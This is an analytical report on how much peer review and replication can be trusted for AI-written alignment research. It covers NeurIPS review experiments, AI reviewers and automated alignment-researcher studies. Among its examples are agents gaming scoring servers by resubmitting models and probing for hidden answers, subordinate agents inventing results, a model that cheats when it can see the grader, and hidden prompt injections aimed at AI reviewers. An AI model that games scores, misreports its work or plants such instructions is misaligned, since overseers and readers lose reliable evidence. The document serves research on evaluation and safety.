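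NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and her fellow chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers, and didn't tell the reviewers that a second committee was judging the same work.

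| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that the other committee would reject an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |

Authors withdrew 118 of the 580 papers in the 2021 column after seeing the first reviews. The 2021 committees' judgement was better than chance, because they would have disagreed on more papers (35%) if they had accepted the same share at random. But each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

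Much of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered them fatally flawed.

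Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for some reviewers being more generous than others, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that reviewers didn't share. They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Higher scores predicted more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. Citations are a crude measure, but the finding is somewhat reassuring for a reader who mainly wants protection from bad work.

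### How many errors get past reviewers

The NeurIPS experiments can't show how many wrong papers get through, because nobody knows which papers were wrong. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by inserting the errors themselves. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues added nine major errors of method to each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, in which the way a trial assigns patients to treatments favours one group, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper had spotted it. Training the reviewers made little difference.

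Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding a given error, at least one would find it about 66% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is often hard for the others too.

Suppose that 20 of 100 submitted papers are wrong and that reviewers accept all 80 sound ones. If the reviewers catch 60% of the wrong papers, 8 get through, so 8 of the 88 accepted papers are wrong, or about 9%. If they catch only 20%, 16 get through, so 16 of the 96 accepted papers are wrong, or about 17%. The author made the same number of errors in both cases, but a reader of the published work is nearly twice as likely to be misled in the second.

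This could happen with AI-written papers if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, unfamiliar kinds of mistake and optimisation for approval leave errors where human reviewers are least likely to find them. Even if an agent made half as many errors as a human author, its accepted papers might be no more reliable. If 10 of its 100 papers were wrong and reviewers caught 20% of those, 8 of the 98 accepted papers (about 8%) would still be wrong.

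### What experts made of AI-written papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for its experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

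The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents did all the engineering, and the reviewers found their opening ideas reasonable. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small tests and didn't find better ones. After several signals inside the table model failed to detect a change in the data, one agent concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The other reviewer, David Africa, found the experiments bizarre and the writing so heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

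The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions themselves, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the grades, and that two papers are a very small sample. They also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help. But the reviewers' objections were specific, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had many of the same faults. Neither paper failed because of dishonesty, as Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

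AI-written papers have also passed review. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. The reviewers didn't know who had written which papers. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. That year, a language-research conference accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, for its main programme, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

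These cases show that an AI can write a paper that reviewers will accept, but not how often it does so. Sakana's result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is known. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many papers and announce only the successes. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, someone who submitted ten papers would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted.

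### More papers than reviewers can read

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 received 19,814 submissions, which needed about 80,000 reviews. As a field grows, conferences have to rely on less experienced reviewers and on software that sometimes matches papers to unsuitable reviewers. Tired or hurried reviewers may also be too lenient. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the NeurIPS 2014 deadline were shorter, gave higher scores and expressed less confidence.

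However, more submissions don't have to make review less consistent. Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the committees disagreed about as often as before. The conference had expanded its pool of reviewers to more than 8,000. A field that attracts more human authors also gains more people who can review.

AI agents increase the number of papers but not the number of people who can review them. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote roughly 1,500 short papers on the ten faults, working on each fault for at most two days. With four reviewers per paper, that project would need about 6,000 reviews. People could review only the papers the agents ranked highest, but they would then rely on the agents' ranking and see little of what went wrong.

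### AI reviewers

AI systems could do the reviewing, but how well they catch errors depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and gave the papers to twelve reviewing systems. The errors included wrong signs in equations, inconsistent figures, misreported citations and contradictions between sections. Detection rates ranged from about 1% for the worst system on one set of papers to 81% for the best system on the other.

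Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Long, detailed instructions helped most systems. One agent that could run code wrote no scripts when it had only the short request, but with the detailed instructions it wrote 21 and found more than twice as many errors. It never looked up the cited papers, although it could have.

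Most of these systems raised few false alarms. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Zubeldia and colleagues judged 30% of them false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, but they used part of a reviewing system they had built to make that judgement, so both figures may be rough. They tested only errors with a definite location. They did not measure whether a reviewer notices a missing control or an interpretation that the results don't support, which are the problems that matter most in a safety judgement.

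Other tests have given worse results. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that caught 27% of the logical errors inserted into 115 papers, more than its rivals did. It sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review. Two older models that Alharbi tested on submissions to ICLR 2026 found 12.1% of the inserted errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. They also gave every group of papers an average score of at least 7 out of 10, including one that human reviewers had given 3.4.

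AI reviewers can be misled in ways that people wouldn't expect. Showing Alharbi's models the figures raised their scores but made them less likely to find errors, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Authors can also mislead AI reviewers on purpose. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews, hidden in white text or tiny type. A human editor can search for hidden text, but an agent trained to get good reviews from an AI reviewer could learn subtler ways to mislead it without anyone intending this. If the author and the reviewer are similar models, they may also share the error that the review was meant to catch.

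The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could consult several AI reviewers. These reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. One tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

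### What agreement with experts shows

A model's ability to find a wrong sign is easier to grade than its ability to judge whether a piece of alignment research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests the second ability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

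Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks.

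The human figure should also be interpreted cautiously. Estimated agreement was only 53% before the researchers talked to one another. After discussion, it rose to 68% for judgements they held with strong confidence, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Researchers would presumably agree less often about an ordinary pair of proposals.

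Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts because no answer key exists, but agreeing with experts is different from being right. If the researchers prefer the better proposal in 80% of the pairs, a model that always chose the better one would score 80%, while a model that copied all the researchers' mistakes would score 100%. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly, but their decisions wouldn't be correct.

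Agreement with experts is still evidence where the experts have often been able to find out whether they were right. A statistician has seen many analyses fail and learned why, so a model that shares her judgements about analyses has probably picked up something useful. Alignment researchers have had fewer chances to learn whether their ideas work on very capable models. If a reviewer's opinions are wrong, she will favour papers that share her mistakes. High agreement on a benchmark like TASTE would therefore show that a model could stand in for a human reviewer, with the same blind spots. TASTE also tests judgements about proposals, and someone who can choose a promising project may still fail to notice that its results are wrong.

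### What review would have to add for AI authors

Reviewers of an agent's paper would need to check some things they normally assume. The most useful thing to give them along with the paper is a complete log that the agent can't edit. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft. A reviewer with only the PDF would not have known about them, and would not have known if the main agent had missed one.

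The log should include failed runs and abandoned methods so that reviewers can tell whether a result came from the agent's only attempt or was the best of 150. For the same reason, whoever submits the paper should say how many other papers the agent wrote on the question and report what every AI reviewer said about the drafts, not just the most lenient review.

Someone should also rerun the code to check whether it produces the reported numbers. Doing this for every paper might be too expensive, but reviewers can learn a lot from a random sample. If 5% of an agent's papers contain numbers that a rerun would show to be false, rerunning 60 papers chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The agent mustn't know in advance which papers the reviewers will choose.

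Experts needed days to review each paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and reading the logs takes far longer than reading the paper, so AI systems will probably have to do most of the reading and pass suspicious passages to people. Editors could test this process by inserting known errors into some of the papers and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would then know roughly whether their own catch rate was closer to 60% or to 20%. But they can insert only errors that someone has thought of, so reviewers may catch fewer of the alien mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect than the test indicates.

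### Proofs, measurements and safety judgements under review

Acceptance is only modest evidence that a proof written in ordinary prose is correct, because reviewers don't have to check every line and one committee can miss an error that another finds. If Lean has checked the proof, reviewers can spend their time on the formal statement, its assumptions and whether the result matters. People are well suited to this work, and AI authorship makes it harder only by increasing the number of theorems to read.

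Conventional review adds little credibility to a measurement reported by an agent, because the reviewer has to assume the things that are in doubt. Review adds much more if the reviewer has the full log and someone has rerun the code. She can then concentrate on whether the comparison was fair and whether the benchmark measures what the agent says it measures.

Peer review gives the least support to safety judgements. By checking complete logs and rerunning the code, reviewers could confirm that the agent had reported its tests honestly, but they would still have to decide what the tests imply about a very capable model, and nobody has measured how often they judge this correctly. A developer could ask two separate committees and refuse to release the model unless both approved. If each independently caught 60% of wrong judgements, only 16% would get past both. But if hardly anyone could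 recognise the errors, the second committee would add very little, and its approval would mostly make the developer more confident.

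## Replication

An editor who reruns an agent's code learns whether it produces the numbers in the paper, but not whether the method would work again if someone trained the model from scratch, or whether it would still look good under a different test. Scientists sometimes call all three checks replication, but each exposes different errors.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Suppose an agent reports that its training method closes half of the gap on deception benchmarks for Gemma-2-2B. The easiest check is to rerun the code on the same data with the same seeds. If the score is much lower, the agent may have invented the number, or changed the code after the run and forgotten to mention it. But a rerun won't reveal that a score came from luck or a bug. If the agent tried nine seeds and kept the best one, that seed will produce the same high score again, and so will a bug that inflates the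 score.

Someone could instead repeat the experiment with new seeds, new training examples and new code written from the paper's description. If the original result came from luck or a bug, the repeat probably won't reproduce it. The repeat will also fail if the method depends on a step that the paper leaves out. But it still uses the original benchmark. If that benchmark gives full marks for refusing to answer, both experiments may show a large gain for a model that only refuses more often.

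Testing the same claim by another method could catch a flaw in the benchmark. For example, a tester could question the trained model over several turns and see whether it says things it has shown it knows to be false. If the model does badly, though, the benchmark may be at fault, or the conversation may be measuring something else.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) uses "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data, "robustness" for getting a similar result from other reasonable analyses of the same data, and "replicability" for asking the same question with new data. A finding that lacks robustness depends on choices that another competent analyst might have made differently.

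Even a fresh repeat of a study is never exact. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, consider a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example. Someone repeating it now could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. Experiments on AI models avoid some of this difficulty, because a saved copy of Gemma-2-2B doesn't change over time. But if the claim is about language models in general, someone still has to decide which newer models it covers.

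### Why it matters that someone could check

Scientists repeat very few published results. In 2012 Matthew Makel and colleagues estimated that about 1% of the articles in 100 leading psychology journals were replications. Readers believe many unrepeated results partly because someone could repeat them, and that possibility gives authors a reason to be careful. Other researchers may also discover a mistake by accident, when something they try to build on the result doesn't work.

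The possibility of replication has to be realistic, however. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. A lack of reported problems with a result is also weak evidence for it if nobody has tried to use it. Most methods that AI agents produce will probably go unused, since readers will look at the few with the highest scores. The threat of exposure also doesn't deter the agents.

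Repeating an agent's experiments can take little computing time. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures, each method was trained for about half an hour on one graphics processor. Retraining all 1,601 methods would therefore take about 800 hours of processor time, or 16 hours on fifty processors. Repeating that many psychology experiments would take far longer. A laboratory could routinely retrain every method that an agent proposes, leaving its researchers to work out why some of the scores had changed.

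### The record in human science

In the best-known large test of published findings, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. It used the original materials where possible and samples large enough to give, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the replications differed from the originals in ways that might explain their failure.

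Laboratory biology has had similar trouble. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported 97 valid attempts to replicate 47 experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers applied.

In SCORE, the largest recent project, 865 researchers examined papers published in social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. They tested the three kinds of repeatability on different sets of papers.

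| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same analysis, same data | 143 | 74% of papers reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Other reasonable analyses, same data | 100 | 74% of analyses reached the original conclusion |
| Same question, new data | 164 | 49% of papers replicated |

In the first check, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when the authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% did when the SCORE teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In the second check, at least five analysts worked independently on each paper. Only 34% of their analyses came very close to the original effect size, so analysts who agreed that an effect existed often disagreed about its size.

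For the third check, Tyner and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Small samples can't explain much of this, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false, because the replication may have been badly designed, or the effect may depend on a detail that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria of success, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across all 13.

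Machine learning is closer to alignment research than psychology is. In 2019 Edward Raff reported trying to implement the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeding with 63.5% of them. If half of an agent's findings failed to replicate, readers would have reason to be cautious about the rest, but the agent might be doing no worse than many human authors.

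People can often tell which findings by human researchers are doubtful. In SCORE, two methods of collecting people's forecasts correctly predicted replication outcomes 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods weren't consistently effective, although they came from a programme that began in 2019, before today's language models. People may not forecast as well for AI-written papers, because they learned what a doubtful result looks like from human-written ones.

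### When an agent can try twenty times

Replication is especially valuable when researchers can make many attempts and report the best. Suppose a field has 100 ideas for reducing deception that work and 1,000 that don't. An experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the ideas that work (its power) and 5% of those that don't. If researchers test every idea once, they will get 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 62% of the positive results will be true.

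Now suppose an agent tests each idea in 20 independent experiments and reports the best. Nearly all of the 100 working ideas will produce at least one positive result. So will most of the useless ones, because the chance of at least one false positive in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agent will report about 642 useless ideas as successes along with the 100 that work, so only about 13% of its reported successes are real. A reader who thinks the agent ran one experiment per idea will estimate 62%.

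If each reported success gets one fresh, independent test, about 80 of the 100 working ideas will pass, along with about 32 of the 642 useless ones. An idea that passes then has about a 71% chance of working, up from about 13% before the test. Each positive test multiplies the odds that an idea works by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.8/0.05 = 16, so a second fresh success would raise the chance to about 98%.

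The agent could also have reported all 20 results. A working idea would have succeeded about 16 times and a useless one about once, so the full record would have left almost no doubt about whether the idea works. The reader misjudges the idea because she doesn't know about the other 19 attempts.

These figures assume that the agent keeps testing the same idea. If it tests 20 different ideas once each and reports every success, each reported success still has a 62% chance of being true, but the best score will usually be too high. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about five points too high on average, and a new measurement of the winning method will probably be lower.

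Human researchers do all of this too, but a team that needs a month for each experiment can't try 20 times before a deadline. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Even an honest agent can therefore try enough experiments to get impressive results by chance, so those results need a fresh test after the search.

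### The April study of nine agents

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers show how such searches work in practice. In the first, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research how weak teachers can train strong students. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

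The measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

For example, if the weak teacher scored 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, a student that scored 79.4% would have a PGR of 0.97.

Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents shared findings and code, and could send predictions as often as they liked to a separate server that held the correct answers and returned a score. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic says their score was still almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

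Unlimited scoring created the same problem as picking the best of 20 attempts. In an extreme case, an agent would try many seeds, keep the model with the luckiest result and use it to train the next generation. Some agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

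The researchers ran a better test by applying two of the methods to tasks that had played no part in the search: judging mathematical answers and computer code. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method's original score wasn't mainly luck, but the other method's failure in coding shows that a high score in one domain may not carry over to another.

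The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced no clear gain, is less informative than it may seem. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They blame the crude way their adaptation extracted the larger model's preferences. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

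### The August study of ten failures

The August study used stronger agents and had more safeguards against chance results. The system froze each agent's short paper before training began, so the agent couldn't change its account after seeing the score. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the target model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

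The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. Anthropic repeated the whole search on deception several times and reported an average of 85% in its August summary. This suggests the search reliably finds something that works, although each figure is still the best of many scores.

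Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on the benchmark that the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and with Petri, an automated auditor that places a model in adversarial situations for up to five turns of conversation. The gains held up on the larger models. In the Petri test, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. This test used a different method and is the most convincing of the three, because the researchers had already used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their results didn't generalise.

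For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues tested each idea by training with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting new agents from the human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

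This comparison favours the agents because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the checks on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better. They suggest that agents could find many promising methods and people could refine them.

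In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the released model closed 72%. This time Petri supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so Petri no longer served as a separate test.

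In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the monitors found, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts used more than one of these methods. Only the repeated submissions worked, and only one of them reached the top three for its failure. But taking the best of 150 scores also pushes the result upwards even when none of them involve cheating, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and catching cheats cannot prevent that.

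They list other limits. The benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. The methods might have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the improvements might not survive further training on other tasks. Some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark covers them. Others may appear only when a model works for days at a time, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour.

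Chen, Wen and Kirchner also toned down their claims. In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that an objective benchmark decided whether a fix worked. In the later version, they call the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead, drop "reliably" from the title and limit the title's claim to well-characterised failures. The change is sensible because a benchmark can apply the same rule to every method and still be wrong about what counts as deception.

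### Results that repeat on the wrong measure

Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. If a single honesty score typically has a random error of four points, the average of 16 independent scores has a random error of about one. If the test also overstates every model's honesty by ten points, the average will still be ten points too high, but it will look much more trustworthy.

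A model can do well on a proxy for alignment without being aligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated freely on benchmarks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, however, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do the things it had refused. A laboratory that used only the ordinary tests could have repeated them many times without finding anything wrong.

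In the April study's mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues found that tricks of this kind kept working on harder test problems from other sources. The high score was therefore repeatable, but it didn't measure how well the strong model learned from the weak teacher, which the experiment was meant to study.

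Testing by another method can reveal the gap. In the August study, Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which the agents could use only methods that a language model judged novel. Both did at least as well as the ordinary searches on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse, which repeating only the benchmarks would not have revealed.

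However, every available method might miss the same thing, and someone still has to argue that a very capable model's behaviour in safe tests is a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Carlsmith accepts that people have to interpret test results and work out which measurement is closer to what they care about, but points out that they can keep going back to the experiments. That helps as long as some experiment would turn out differently if their interpretation were wrong.

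### Correction that may come too late

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because they kept testing their ideas, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works less well in fields like psychology, where ideas are harder to test. Even where it works, a field's reliability can rise and fall over time. Bowkis and colleagues think most alignment research at a given moment could be right or wrong without anyone being able to tell which.

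In most fields that is tolerable, because mistakes don't need to be corrected quickly. The psychology papers that the Open Science Collaboration tested had been in print for about seven years, and the mistaken ones had probably wasted some money and effort. Developers act on an overall safety assessment much sooner, and if it is too optimistic, they may do so before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on repeated trials to correct such judgements and need agents that judge well the first time.

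Others think developers will have many chances to learn. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who says of alignment that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that a new model won't suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because it needs a lot of capital, improves fairly slowly during training and follows a very smooth trend of progress. If he is right, a misaligned model will cause damage that people can survive and study before a more dangerous one exists. Hacker Opus is an example of such learning, since Anthropic built it partly in response to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

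Researchers can also create failures in safe conditions by building "model organisms", which are models with deliberate flaws, and checking whether a proposed method finds or removes the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues agree that tests on weaker models are informative, partly because current models often write down their bad intentions or deceive people clumsily. But they doubt that the same methods will keep working on models more capable than people.

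Releasing a model in stages provides feedback too. Suppose a developer first lets a small group use a model for 10,000 tasks and sees no serious incidents. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below about 3 in 10,000. A full release covering 100 million tasks could still produce almost 30,000 incidents. But if the next stage covers a million tasks, also without an incident, the limit falls to about 3 in a million. The developer can stop at any stage if something goes wrong.

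This calculation assumes that incidents occur at random and at the same rate in every stage. It works for a model that occasionally deletes the wrong file, but not for one that behaves well until it has more access or less supervision, because the early stages include only the conditions in which that model behaves well.

Both sides therefore seem right, but about different failures. Repeated trial can correct mistakes about failures that appear early, are visible and do limited harm, which include most of the failures agents have studied so far. Garriga-Alonso's argument also gives some reason to expect warnings before a catastrophe. But it depends on a forecast of how smoothly AI will progress, so a developer that relied on it would need to be confident in that forecast as well as in its own tests.

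### What a repeat is worth for each claim

Repeating the check of a formal proof takes little effort, since anyone can run the proof checker again. The result should be the same, so a second run adds little unless someone doubts the first. If a theorem has only a prose proof, a second proof by a different route would add more support, because the two proofs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Replication has no other use in mathematics, but experiments can test whether real judges or models meet a theorem's assumptions.

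Replication is the best available reason to trust measured claims, and it works nearly as well for AI authors as for human ones. The highest score from a long search is weak evidence. A reader can be much more confident in scores from people who didn't run the search, retrained the method with new seeds, and tested it on a benchmark that wasn't used to choose it. The agent's sincerity then hardly matters, because the new scores don't depend on its own report. These scores support claims only about the models and tests used, so claims about larger models or different kinds of tasks have to be tested separately.

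Replication can't give a safety judgement the same support, because other researchers can repeat every test behind it and confirm every number, but can't safely repeat the event it is about. Replication can justify a more limited judgement, such as that a model is safe enough for a thousand closely monitored users for a month, provided that any failure would be visible and recoverable. If the developer then wants to give the model more freedom, someone has to judge how far the month's results apply to the new situation.
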